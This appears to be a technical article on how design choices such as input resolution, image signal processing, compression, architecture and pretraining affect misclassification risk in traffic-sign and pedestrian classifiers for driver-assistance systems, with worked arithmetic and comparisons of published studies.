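# Design choices and misclassification risk in neural network classifiers for driver-assistance systems

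## What does a driver-assistance classifier do, and which of its mistakes matter?

Driver-assistance systems are vehicle functions that warn, brake or steer while a human driver remains responsible for the car. Common examples are traffic sign recognition, automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. All three depend on software that identifies what is in a camera image, such as a 50 km/h sign, a pedestrian or a lane marking. Within this software, the classifier is the neural network, or the part of an object detector, that assigns an image or a region of an image to one of a fixed list of classes. A misclassification is an assignment to the wrong class. This includes labelling a real object as background, which engineers call a miss, and labelling background as an object, which they call a false alarm.

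Building a classifier involves many choices, from the size of the input image to the way the finished software runs on the car's chip. Mirzarazi, Danishvar and Mousavi (2024) argue in *The Safety Risks of AI-Driven Solutions in Autonomous Road Vehicles* that developers must make these choices carefully to keep the risk of frequent misclassification on the road low. How much weight this claim deserves depends on what counts as frequent and which mistakes can hurt people.

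### From camera frame to warning

As a car approaches a 50 km/h sign, a camera behind its windscreen might record 30 frames a second. The camera's sensor measures how much light falls on each pixel. An image signal processor (ISP), which may be hardware or software, turns these readings into an image by reconstructing the colours, adjusting the brightness and suppressing noise. The image often has more pixels than the network can process in time, so the software crops it, shrinks it or does both. The size of the resulting image is the input resolution, and at that size a distant sign may cover only a few dozen pixels.

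The network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in data, processes it, applies a simple non-linear function (the activation function) and passes the result to the next layer (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*). In image networks, most layers are usually convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the picture and register where a pattern occurs. Early filters typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations such as a red ring or the shape of a digit.

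The last layer produces one raw number z for each class. A function called softmax converts these numbers into scores between 0 and 1:

score of class k = exp(z of class k) / sum of exp(z) over all classes

Suppose the list had only three classes, the speed limits 50, 60 and 80, and the raw numbers were 4, 2 and 1. The softmax scores would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the classifier would output "50". The scores add up to 1 (apart from rounding) whatever the picture shows, so a sign missing from the list still gets a label from it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the car supplier Bosch, therefore warns against reading a softmax score as the probability that the answer is right.

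The software then decides whether to act on the classifier's output. It may compare the top score with a threshold and check the label against earlier frames before it shows the speed limit on the dashboard, sounds a warning or passes the limit to the cruise control. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more real signs unreported.

The effect of a wrong label depends on how much of the driving the car has taken over. The usual scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. A chart in SAE Update's *Driver distraction a major concern in semi-automated driving* (2022) summarizes it. Level 0 features, which in the chart include automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning, only warn or help briefly. Level 1 features support the driver with either steering, as lane centering does,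 or speed, as adaptive cruise control does. Level 2 features do both at once. At all three levels, the person in the driver's seat is driving and has to supervise constantly. J3016 itself does not count emergency braking or lane keeping assistance as driving automation, because they intervene briefly and leave the driver's role unchanged.

The table of levels in Mirzarazi and colleagues wrongly describes Level 2 as the car accelerating and braking while the driver steers, which is a Level 1 function. Such confusion is widespread. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that J3016 remains the prevalent taxonomy but lacks the clarity its audience needs to understand it.

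### How the network learns its classes

The network learns its filters from correctly labelled images that developers collect. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside its layers, until its scores fit the labels. The loss function measures how badly they fit. The standard choice for classification is cross-entropy, which for a single image equals −ln(p), where p is the network's score for the correct class. In the example above, the loss is −ln(0.84), or about 0.17, if the sign reads 50, and −ln(0.11), or about 2.2, if it reads 60. Training lowers the average loss over many images in small steps.

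Cross-entropy does not account for what a mistake would do on the road. Abrecht and colleagues point out that labelling a person as road is more dangerous than labelling a bus as a truck, yet cross-entropy gives both mistakes the same loss whenever the correct class receives the same score.

Developers divide their labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights. They use the validation set to choose settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the size of the steps, and to detect overfitting, which is when the network fits its training images closely but does poorly on new ones. Mirzarazi and colleagues recommend using the test set only once, at the end, to get an unbiased estimate of performance on unseen data. That estimate depends on keeping the sets separate. Cars record video, and Willers and colleagues note that consecutive frames look much alike.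 A developer who shuffles frames at random therefore puts near-copies of the training images into the test set and overestimates the network's performance.

### Which mistakes can cause harm

A sign recogniser can miss a sign, report one that is not there, or confuse two signs. Which mistake is worst depends on the function that uses the output. A missed 50 km/h sign leaves an outdated limit on the dashboard. A false 30 km/h sign on a motorway is an annoyance if the car only displays it, but a danger if cruise control slows the car to match it in fast traffic. In emergency braking, a miss can cause the car to hit a pedestrian, and a false alarm can make it brake hard with another vehicle close behind. Mirzarazi and colleagues describe a lane-keeping case in which a stationary road closure blocks the car's lane several hundred metres ahead, the next lane is free and another vehicle approaches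 in the third. If the system misjudges whether the car can drive over the object, or fails to recognise the road markings, it may brake abruptly or change lanes for no reason.

Many classifier mistakes harm nobody. Willers and colleagues describe a car with an emergency brake, travelling at 30 km/h, that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car needs a minute to get there, and in that time a camera running at 30 frames a second captures 1,800 more frames in which the system could detect the pedestrian. Common metrics nevertheless give this miss the same weight as a miss directly in front of the car.

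Safety engineers deal with the difference by treating risk as a product. In the version that Abrecht and colleagues use,

risk = exposure × severity

where exposure is how often a situation arises and severity is how much harm it can do. On an arbitrary scale of severity, a mistake that occurs 600 times a year with severity 1 carries the same risk as one that occurs six times with severity 100. An ordinary error rate captures something of the first factor and nothing of the second. Developers have to add severity deliberately, for example by giving dangerous cases more weight in the loss function or more copies in the training data.

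The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, sets out the steps by which a weakness in the software leads to an injury. It covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing is broken, a problem that ISO (2022) considers particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning. Faults such as failed hardware and programming errors are covered by an older standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 applies to emergency intervention systems and to automation from Level 1 upwards.

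The chain begins with a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the specification or performance of a component. The weakness has no effect until a circumstance on the road, known as a triggering condition, activates it. The component then produces a wrong output (an "output insufficiency" in the standard). This output, alone or together with others, contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Harm follows only if the traffic situation makes it possible and nobody regains control in time.

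Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch illustrate the chain with a stop sign at an intersection. Somebody has placed an adversarial patch in the scene, a pattern designed to mislead neural networks, and the car's sign detector misses the sign. The patch is the triggering condition, the missed sign is the output insufficiency, and the car's failure to stop is the hazardous behaviour. The detector's weakness stems from brittleness, the tendency of networks to change their answer when an image is altered in ways that leave its meaning intact. They call such an underlying source of weakness a safety concern.

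The patch is a slightly awkward illustration of ISO 21448, since the standard excludes cybersecurity threats and a patch that an attacker puts up is arguably one. The other example avoids this problem. The car meets an unfamiliar type of sign that also requires it to stop, and the network, which the developers never trained on anything similar, does not recognise it. If the network mistakes the new sign for a different sign that requires stopping, the car still stops and the wrong label does no harm.

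In driver assistance, the human driver can also keep an error from causing harm. ISO gives the example of a Level 2 highway assistant with a camera that monitors the driver's attention. Harm occurs only if one triggering condition sends the car on a wrong path, the driver is too inattentive to correct it, and a second triggering condition keeps the camera from detecting the inattention. Most misclassifications should not come close to causing harm, but crash investigations show that some do cause it.

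### How many mistakes are frequent?

Mirzarazi and colleagues give no figure for "frequent". ISO's sample criterion for an acceptable risk, "one accident per X km", also leaves developers to work out X. As an invented but plausible example, suppose a car passes 60,000 signs a year, about 164 a day, and its recogniser misreads 1% of them. It would make 600 mistakes a year, or between one and two a day. An accuracy of 99% would look respectable in a research paper, but a driver who saw the results would probably stop trusting the display within a week.

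The 1% in this calculation is a rate per sign. Developers often measure a rate per image instead, and a car takes many images of each sign. If the sign is legible from 60 metres, a car at 100 km/h has it in view for about two seconds, or some 65 frames. The software can combine several of them, for instance by majority vote. With five frames, the vote goes wrong only if at least three frames are wrong (assuming, pessimistically, that the wrong frames all agree on the same false label). If each frame fails with probability p = 0.01, and independently of the others, the chance of a wrong vote is

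10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. Over 60,000 signs this comes to 0.6 mistakes a year. The result collapses if the frames do not fail independently.

| Frames in the vote | Mistakes a year if frames fail independently | Mistakes a year if all frames of a sign fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 3 | 18 | 600 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 600 |

In the right-hand column, 1% of the frames are wrong because the network misclassifies 1% of the signs in every frame. Voting across frames doesn't correct these errors, because the network gives every frame of a sign the same label.

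Real recognisers presumably fall somewhere between the two columns, but even a small share of errors that repeat in every frame causes most of the mistakes. If a tenth of the wrong frames belong to signs that are misread in every frame, and the rest are scattered at random, the car consistently misreads 0.1% of its signs, or 60 a year. After a five-frame vote, the scattered errors add less than one mistake a year.

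There are reasons to expect both persistent and scattered errors. Low sun, a dirty windscreen or a sign type missing from the training data will usually affect the whole approach, and consecutive frames are so similar that an error in one is likely to recur in the next. However, Abrecht and colleagues describe detectors that find an object in some frames of a short video and miss it in others, although the scene has hardly changed. They give no rates, so the split between persistent and scattered errors has to be measured for each system. The arithmetic still gives a way to rank design choices: those that produce persistent errors are more concerning than those that add scattered ones, and a per-frame error rate does not distinguish the two.

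False alarms need a separate calculation because there are so many more opportunities for them. A pedestrian detector running at 30 frames a second processes 108,000 frames an hour, and on a motorway practically none of them contains a pedestrian. A false alarm in one frame out of 100,000 would mean about one an hour, and each would cause an emergency stop if the car braked on a single frame. Waiting for later frames to confirm a detection helps, but a prediction that comes too late can do as much damage as a false one. Five frames take about a sixth of a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels nearly five metres.

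### Two maps of where mistakes begin

Mirzarazi and colleagues divide building a classifier into four stages and assign risk factors to each. The first stage is the architecture, which they take to include image resolution, colour space, the method of shrinking the image, the type of layer and the activation function. They write that too small an input deprives the later layers of information, while too large an input may lead to overfitting. The second stage is training, where the main choices are the learning rate (the size of the steps), the optimisation method and the loss function. Too high a learning rate makes training unstable, while too low a rate slows it down and, in their view, also encourages overfitting.

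At the third stage, implementation, they observe that developers rely on general-purpose software libraries that do not follow the coding rules of ISO 26262. The fourth stage is verification and validation, where the danger is that tests cover too little. They list methods ranging from endurance drives to injecting noise into sensor data. They also propose remedies, including plausibility checks and combining camera with radar, which they say can "drastically reduce" the risk of misclassification, though they do not say by how much.

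The whole paper lacks figures. Its authors appeal to their professional experience, in which many theoretically sound solutions showed serious safety flaws in practice. Their conclusion mentions experiments at a leading research centre, but they describe none, and the data statement reads "No new data were created or analyzed in this study." Measurements are to follow in a later paper. The authors also consider safety risk metrics practically infeasible to calculate for networks with many layers, and prefer to count correct and incorrect answers. The map is therefore a useful and quite broad checklist, but it doesn't show whether a badly chosen learning rate would lead to one misread sign a year per driver or six hundred.

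Abrecht and colleagues organise the same subject by cause, listing fourteen safety concerns in four groups. Several of these concerns refer to the operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, weather, light and traffic in which a function is designed to work.

| Group | Safety concerns, in plain words |
|---|---|
| Open-world context | Nobody can specify the ODD in full detail; the data cover it incompletely; it changes over time |
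| Data and data set preparation | Information leaks between training and test data; labels are poor; the data contain biases; development data differ from what the car's own sensors deliver |
| Network characteristics | Choices in model building have side effects; estimates of uncertainty are unreliable; small changes in the input alter the answer; humans cannot follow how the network reaches it |
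| Analysis and evaluation | Intended, specified and actual behaviour diverge; metrics ignore relevance to safety; predictions for rare cases remain unknown |

The list grew out of nine concerns that Willers and colleagues, also at Bosch, had published four years earlier, and the later authors revised it after discussions with safety experts and engineers. It too rests on expert judgement and gives no frequencies. The Bosch authors left out networks that give one label to a whole image, reasoning that a car needs to know where objects are as well as what they are. The list therefore covers a detector that finds and names signs in the full frame, but not a second network that receives only the cropped sign and returns one label. Poor labels or gaps in the data would presumably harm that second network in much the same way.

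The two maps differ most in emphasis. Nearly everything the Brunel paper discusses under architecture and training fits into a single Bosch concern, the side effects of choices in model building. Seven of the fourteen Bosch concerns deal with the outside world and the data. The Brunel paper has comparatively little of its own on these, beyond the division of the data into three sets and a table entry that calls for a safety analysis of the data. If the Bosch proportions are right, a developer could tune every setting on the Brunel map and leave most sources of persistent error untouched. But the number of entries on a list is a poor guide to how many misclassified signs each entry causes. Measuring that takes experiments that change one choice and hold the others fixed.

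## How do image processing and resolution limit what the network can tell apart?

Input resolution is one of the easier choices to isolate in such an experiment, because a developer can train the same network on the same pictures at several sizes and count the mistakes at each size. Geometry gives a rough idea of the results to expect.

### How many pixels a sign covers

A camera's focal length, expressed in pixels, relates the size of an object to its size in the picture. For a lens without distortion it is

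f = (W / 2) / tan(θ / 2)

where W is the width of the image in pixels and θ is the horizontal angle of view. A camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree view has a focal length of 960 / tan 30°, or about 1,663 pixels. An object of width S at distance Z covers f × S / Z pixels, so a sign 0.6 metres wide is about 10 pixels wide at 100 metres.

Shrinking the image to half its width halves f, the focal length in pixels. The sign then reaches 10 pixels at a distance of 50 metres instead of 100, and a car at 100 km/h covers that 50-metre difference in 1.8 seconds.

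| Image width | Sign at 100 m | Sign at 50 m | Sign at 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,920 pixels | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | 40 pixels |
| 960 pixels | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 20 pixels |
| 480 pixels | 2.5 pixels | 5 pixels | 10 pixels |

The network has to resolve details much smaller than the sign. A 60 differs from an 80 mainly in the gap at the upper right of the 6. If that gap is 5 cm wide, it shrinks below one pixel beyond 83 metres, or beyond 42 metres in the half-size image. The gap then blends with the strokes around it, leaving at most a slight difference in brightness between the two digits.

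Lower resolution also leaves fewer frames for a majority vote. If halving the resolution also halves the distance at which a sign is legible, from 60 metres to 30, a car at 100 km/h collects about 32 legible frames of the sign instead of 65. Adding frames from further away doesn't help much, because the sign is too small in all of them.

### What resolution and delay do to driving

A larger image takes longer to process. The computation in a convolutional layer grows with the number of pixels, so doubling both width and height roughly quadruples it. Meanwhile the car keeps moving. With speed v, deceleration a and a delay L between camera and brakes, the stopping distance is

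v² / (2a) + vL

At 100 km/h, each additional 50 milliseconds of delay adds 1.4 metres.

Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, varied resolution and delay separately in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their end-to-end driving model turns a camera image directly into steering, throttle and brake commands without labeling objects. If it runs a red light, it may have failed to detect the light or made a bad decision.

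In one study, researchers further trained an existing driving network to accept images at full size and at 0.75 of the width and height, which removes 44% of the pixels. They also delayed the network's commands by a fixed time to imitate slower computation. They tested each configuration in 12 runs, covering four routes in two simulated towns at three traffic densities.

| Input scale and delay | Red lights run, all 12 runs | Average lane crossings per run | Runs with a collision |
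|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 50 ms | 42 | 6.7 | 2 |
| 0.75, 100 ms | 43 | 11.3 | 3 |
| 1.0, 100 ms | 14 | 9.8 | 1 |
| 1.0, 150 ms | 18 | 66.5 | 7 |

In the two middle rows, which have the same delay, the smaller image led to three times as many red-light violations. Lane crossings rose only slightly, by far less than they varied between runs. This is roughly what we would expect, since a traffic light covers few pixels and a lane marking runs through much of the picture. The paper's conclusion nevertheless lists lane crossings among the things that get worse at lower resolution, which contradicts its results section.

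Delay had nearly the opposite effect. Doubling it from 50 to 100 milliseconds with the smaller images did not change how many red lights the car ran, but raising it from 100 to 150 milliseconds with full-size images increased lane crossings almost sevenfold. At 200 milliseconds, the car rarely finished its route.

Part of the gap in red lights may reflect differences in training rather than resolution, because the original network had learned from 270,000 full-size frames and the additional training at both sizes used only 50,000. The experiment also included only one run for each combination of route and traffic density. The delays were assumed rather than measured on a car's chip.

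Weng and Yun obtained their best overall result by switching image sizes during the drive, using the full image within 5 metres of a traffic light and the small one otherwise. With delays of 50 and 100 milliseconds, the network ran 15 red lights and had no collisions. The simulator supplied the positions of the lights, which a real car would have to look up on a map. A map would be of little use for temporary speed limits, which it may not contain.

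For sign recognition, resolution seems to matter much more than computation speed. In the example above, halving the image width shortens the recognition distance by 50 metres, while saving 50 milliseconds lengthens it by 1.4 metres. Lane keeping is different because the software corrects the steering continuously, and late corrections can make the car weave.

An earlier test of an end-to-end model covers a wider range of image sizes. *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (2022) trained its model, MILE, at four resolutions, so no size had the advantage of more training. It then tested the model's driving in CARLA, in a town and weather that were not in the training data.

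| Image size in pixels | Red lights run per km | Vehicle collisions per km | Pedestrian collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 × 75 | 3.07 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 240 × 150 | 2.39 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 480 × 300 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 960 × 600 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Red-light violations rose about 24-fold and vehicle collisions about threefold from the largest image size to the smallest. The first halving alone, from 960 to 480 pixels, increased red-light violations more than sevenfold. Pedestrian collisions were too rare to show a steady trend. The results for the three smaller sizes have a reported spread of zero, presumably because each model drove the test only once, so the ratios are rough. Both studies also used simulated images, which lack the dirt, glare and sensor noise of a real windscreen camera.

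### Can an input be too large?

The Brunel paper's warning that too large an input can lead to overfitting is plausible for fully connected layers, where each neuron has a separate weight for every pixel value. A layer of 100 neurons has 307,200 weights for a 32 × 32 colour image and four times as many for a 64 × 64 image. A convolutional layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels has 1,728 weights for a colour image of any size, because it reuses them across the image.

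The MILE results don't show overfitting either. In an unfamiliar town, where an overfitted network should do badly, the CARLA driving score rose with each increase in image size, from 20.9 for the smallest images to 61.1 for the largest. This score is out of 100 and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. With the largest images, MILE scored almost the same, 61.4, in a town used for training. But the training town is harder. The expert program that MILE was trained to imitate scored 81.5 there and 88.4 in the unfamiliar town, so MILE's similar scores in the two towns may hide a modest loss of performance in the unfamiliar one.

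A larger input might still lead to overfitting when a developer has very few images, but for convolutional networks of this kind, delay appears to be the more immediate limit on input size.

The Brunel paper also claims that scaling can enlarge an image without sacrificing its accuracy. Enlarging preserves the original information but adds none. A sign 5 pixels wide that the software stretches to 10 still contains only five columns of measurements. Stretching may help a network that learned its filters on larger signs, but doubling the width and height quadruples the computation in the convolutional layers, which adds delay.

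### Shrinking and cropping

Two images of the same size can differ in quality, depending on how the software shrank them. The crudest method keeps only every nth pixel. Fine patterns then appear as coarse patterns that do not exist in the original, an effect known as aliasing. Suppose the stripes of a railing repeat every 5 pixels and the software keeps every fourth pixel. The railing has 0.2 stripes per pixel and the software takes 0.25 samples per pixel, so the shrunken image shows false stripes at the difference, 0.05 per original pixel, or one every 20 original pixels.

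The remedy is to blur the image slightly before discarding pixels. Averaging each group of four pixels reduces the false stripes in this example to a quarter of their contrast, and smoother filters do better. Bilinear resizing, a common method, uses only the four nearest pixels in its basic form, so it skips some pixels when it shrinks an image by more than a factor of two.

In a small sign, aliasing can make a red ring one pixel thick appear or vanish depending on which columns the software keeps. The sign shifts slightly from frame to frame, so the damage changes too. Some of the resulting mistakes should therefore be scattered, and a vote across frames can correct them. Details that are too fine for the chosen resolution stay lost until the car gets closer. (The network's own layers also shrink the image and can cause aliasing in the same way.)

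Cropping removes the edges of the scene but leaves the remaining pixels unchanged, although the Brunel paper lists it among the operations that distort or blur an image. If the software keeps the central 960 columns of the 1,920-pixel image, the sign at 100 metres is still 10 pixels wide, but the angle of view drops from 60 to 32 degrees. Ten metres ahead of the camera, the full image covers 5.8 metres to each side and the crop covers only 2.9, so an emergency braking function that relied on the crop could not detect a pedestrian waiting 4 metres to the side.

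A developer can avoid this loss by dividing the image into tiles, but the detector then has to run on each tile. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions*, collected 7,785 photographs of 6,000 × 4,000 pixels, too large for ordinary detectors. In one version of their test, they cut the photographs into tiles of 1,280 × 1,280 pixels that overlapped by 300 pixels, so it takes 24 tiles to cover a whole photograph.

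In the other version, they shrank the photographs to a third of their width and left out objects with an area below 32 × 32 pixels, because these would disappear. Such objects would shrink to less than about 11 × 11 pixels, roughly the size of the sign at 100 metres. A detector can therefore do well on the shrunken photographs without recognising anything that small.

### What the image signal processor keeps and discards

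The image signal processor (ISP) alters the sensor's measurements before any resizing. Some of its steps only rearrange the readings, which a network can learn to cope with, but others permanently discard information.

Image processing usually starts with demosaicing. Each pixel of a typical sensor has a filter that admits one colour. Half the pixels measure green, a quarter red and a quarter blue, and the image signal processor (ISP) estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours. A sign that covers 10 × 10 pixels therefore provides only about 25 red readings, even though its red ring may be what marks it as a speed limit. Li and Li (2026) note in *FreqAdapt* that demosaicing can blur fine patterns and create false colours.

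White balance multiplies each colour by its own factor so that grey objects look grey under any light. A network can adapt to a constant factor, but not to values cut off at the format's maximum. For example, if the maximum is 255 and the image signal processor (ISP) multiplies a red value of 200 by 1.5, it stores 255 instead of 300. Green and blue can still rise, so a bright red lamp may shift towards orange or white.

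Tone mapping compresses the sensor's wide range of brightness into the 256 levels of an ordinary image. Take a 12-bit sensor, which distinguishes 4,096 levels, and a pedestrian at night with a reading of 40 against a background of 32. Dividing all readings evenly among 256 levels turns both into 2, and the pedestrian vanishes. A gamma curve, which gives dark tones more room, avoids this:

output = 255 × (reading / 4,095)^(1/2.2)

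The pedestrian now has a value of 31 and the background 28. The extra levels between them come from the bright end of the range, where readings of 3,900 and 4,000 also end up only three levels apart.

The effects of denoising and sharpening are harder to judge because they depend heavily on the settings. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ILLRAW* that denoising can remove fine structures, particularly in dark areas and near overexposed ones. A distant traffic light two pixels wide looks a lot like noise. According to Li and Li, strong sharpening amplifies noise and creates halos around edges.

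The same two researchers offer some evidence on which steps matter most. They replaced the ISP with a small network that learns its settings together with an object detector, and added its functions in groups. They measured the effect in mean average precision (mAP), a detection score from 0 to 100 that reflects misses, false alarms and the placement of the boxes around objects. mAP is not a misclassification rate, so a one-point gain does not mean one fewer mistake in a hundred.

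On photographs taken with a short exposure, the score began at 24.6. Adding colour correction, sharpening and detail enhancement raised it to 25.4. White balance, brightness, gamma and noise reduction then raised it to 26.9, and blending in the original image brought it to 27.2. Brightness and contrast contributed more than sharpness, although adding the groups in a different order might have changed their contributions.

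### Raw or processed images, by day and by night

If the ISP discards information, a network might make fewer mistakes using the sensor's raw readings. Several groups have tested this with object detectors, mostly on still photographs from ordinary cameras. Li and Li compared three kinds of input on five sets of photographs and trained every detector from scratch.

| Photographs | Processed | Raw | Raw with learned processing |
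|---|---|---|---|
| Low-light scenes, short exposure | 24.6 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| The same scenes, long exposure | 31.7 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Dark outdoor scenes, Nikon camera | 26.6 | 26.3 | 29.4 |
| Dark outdoor scenes, Sony camera | 25.5 | 25.8 | 27.3 |
| Mixed light and weather | 18.4 | 18.7 | 21.3 |

Scores on raw and ordinary processed images never differed by more than 0.3 points. Learned processing scored 1.8 to 3.4 points higher than ordinary processing. This gain was larger on long exposures than on short ones, so its benefit was not specific to dark images. The ordinary processed images came from a free conversion program with its default settings, so a carefully tuned automotive image signal processor (ISP) might have reduced the gain.

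Tests underestimate how useful raw images are when the network was first trained on processed ones. Li and colleagues therefore pretrained networks on simulated raw images before fine-tuning them on their own photographs. Their best detector scored 34.8 on raw images and 34.0 on processed ones. With the usual pretraining on processed images, it scored 33.7 on raw images.

Across the six detectors tested this way, the advantage of raw images ranged from nothing to 0.8 points. In low light, it ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 0.7, and was smaller on average than in clear daylight. Rain was the main exception, with gains of 0.3 to 3.2 points. The low-light results support raw input at night less strongly than the usual argument about lost shadow detail would suggest. Darkness and weather mattered far more than image format. On processed images, the best detector scored 37.0 in clear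 daylight, 31.5 in low light and 27.2 in fog, though the scenes photographed also differed between these conditions.

When Wang and colleagues tested the detector Deformable DETR, it scored practically the same on raw images (20.5 points) as on images from a conventional ISP (20.4). They also list a score of 16.6 for processed images, but they copied it from Li and colleagues, who used a different training schedule, so comparing it with 20.5 overstates the advantage of raw images.

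The choice of ISP can matter more than the choice between raw and processed images. When Wang and colleagues compared them on low-light photographs, images from one ISP scored 59.4, images from another scored 54.4, and raw images scored 58.5. On artificially darkened photographs, a conventional ISP scored 78.8, a neural network that imitates an ISP scored 70.9, plain raw images scored 80.3, and the group's own method for raw images scored 84.7. At normal exposure, all of these scored between 85.4 and 88.7, so a developer who tested only by day would hardly have noticed the difference.

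The group also shows examples in which the two ISPs brightened dark regions and the detector then mistook trees for traffic cones. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the error occurs, but they do show that an image can become clearer to a human viewer and still cause false alarms.

Carmakers also have a practical reason to keep an ISP. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception*, note that it reduces the number of bits per pixel early, so the camera has less data to transmit. They propose a small ISP trained together with the detector. It applies one brightness factor to each colour, emphasises informative pixels and then uses a different brightness curve for each region of the image. They report better accuracy than existing methods by day and by night, with less computation. On the evidence so far, fitting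 the ISP to the network looks more promising than removing it.

### Lossy compression

Even after the ISP has processed the images, a camera may produce more data than the car's wiring or storage can handle. A 12-bit sensor with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and 30 frames a second produces about 750 megabits a second. Lossy compression reduces the amount of data by discarding detail whose loss people tend not to notice.

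JPEG, the most familiar compression method, divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, rounding the fine patterns most. Common video formats work similarly.

We can calculate from the rounding when a detail disappears. Vertical stripes one pixel wide are about as fine as the digits on a distant sign. With the example table in the JPEG standard and the quality scale of common software, these stripes survive almost unchanged at quality 90. At quality 50, they disappear if the light and dark stripes differ by less than about 8 of the 256 grey levels. At quality 10, this limit rises to about 35.

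A network should therefore tolerate mild compression but begin to miss small, low-contrast objects as compression increases, such as a distant sign in fog or a pedestrian in dark clothes at night. It should still detect large, bright objects at much stronger compression. An average score over all objects can hide the early losses, so it makes sense to test the network by lowering image quality in steps and recording misses separately for small and faint objects. The calculation shows when a pattern vanishes from the image, but such a test is needed to find the point at which a particular network starts to fail.

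Fisheye cameras, which cover a car's immediate surroundings, capture fewer pixels per degree than the 60-degree front camera. If a fisheye lens spreads 190 degrees evenly over 1,920 pixels, each degree gets about 10 pixels, compared with 29 at the centre of the front camera's image. At a distance of 20 metres, one JPEG block covers about 28 cm of the scene in the fisheye image and 10 cm in the front camera's. A compression setting that keeps a pedestrian's legs distinct in the front camera's image may blur them together in the fisheye image.

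## Which architecture and output choices make mistakes more likely?

Details that survive image processing can still be lost inside the network. Most networks shrink the image further, layer by layer, and then classify the result using only the listed classes. Developers influence both steps when they choose the architecture (the types of layers and their arrangement) and the form of the output.

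### Three ways to process an image

A fully connected layer takes the image as one long list of numbers, with separate weights for each, and has no information about which pixels are neighbours. If every stop sign in the training images is on the right, the weights for the left half are not trained to detect stop signs, and the network may miss a stop sign on the left.

A convolutional layer computes the same small sum at every position (i, j):

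output(i, j) = σ( Σ W(m, n) × input(i + m, j + n) + b )

Here W is the filter, the sum runs over its pixels, b is a constant and σ is the activation function. The formula relies on two assumptions that suit traffic signs well: neighbouring pixels belong together, and a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The drawback is that each output depends on only a small area of the image. A stack of n layers with 3 × 3 filters covers a width of only 2n + 1 pixels, so it takes 20 layers to span a sign 40 pixels wide, unless the network shrinks the image along the way.

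A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and usually adds a code for its position. It then applies an operation known as attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The matrices Q, K and V each have one row per patch, computed from that patch with learned weights, and d is the length of a row of K. The product QKᵀ compares every patch with every other. Softmax turns each patch's comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and the patch receives the average of the rows of V with those weights. A single layer can therefore link opposite corners of the image, but the network has to learn from data that nearby patches usually matter more. Comparing all the patches also takes more computation as images get larger. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so it requires 38,416 comparisons. Doubling the image's width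 and height multiplies this number by 16.

Mirzarazi and colleagues at Brunel call convolutional networks a robust choice for driving, but they also write that convolutional layers can't efficiently model highly complex relationships, and that this would be a weakness in safety-critical tasks. The criticism is fair for a single layer, which relates only nearby parts of its input, but not for a network with dozens of layers. If it applied to whole networks, transformers should beat convolutional networks on difficult signs.

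### Architecture, size and pretraining

The largest recent comparison on traffic signs does not show this. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled over a million images of signs in 454 classes and tested 19 models on them. Each model received cropped signs and had been pretrained, meaning it had already learned from other images. Most were pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled everyday photographs.

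The table gives the percentage of signs that some of these models misclassified. Small signs measured less than 30 × 30 pixels before enlargement. Rare signs belong to classes with fewer than 40 test images, which corresponds to fewer than about 180 training images.

| Network and pretraining | Weights, millions | All signs | Small signs | Rare signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, convolutional, ImageNet labels | 25.6 | 7.4 | 12.3 | 16.2 |
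| ResNet101, convolutional, ImageNet labels | 44.5 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 13.9 |
| ResNeXt50, convolutional, ImageNet labels | 25.0 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 14.7 |
| ConvNeXt, convolutional, ImageNet labels | 50.2 | 5.7 | 9.1 | 12.2 |
| ViT-B/16, transformer, ImageNet labels | 86.6 | 7.6 | 13.8 | 16.9 |
| ViT-B/16, filling in hidden patches (MAE) | 86.6 | 8.4 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| ViT-B/16, matching images to text (CLIP) | 149.6 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 7.1 |

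Some pairs of rows differ in little more than one design choice. ResNeXt50 has almost the same number of weights as ResNet50 but splits its filters into parallel groups, and it misclassified 9.5% of small signs, compared with 12.3% for ResNet50. ResNet101 has the same design as ResNet50 and nearly twice as many weights, but its error rate was only 1.1 percentage points lower. Pretraining made a much larger difference. Among models that process the image with the same type of transformer, the error rate on small signs ranged from 6.9% to 16.7%.

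The result for CLIP overstates what a developer could gain by changing the pretraining method alone. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, far more than ImageNet contains, and it classifies a sign by comparing its image with a text for each class. CLIP's 149.6 million weights include the part that processes text. The researchers adjusted the training settings for each architecture, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

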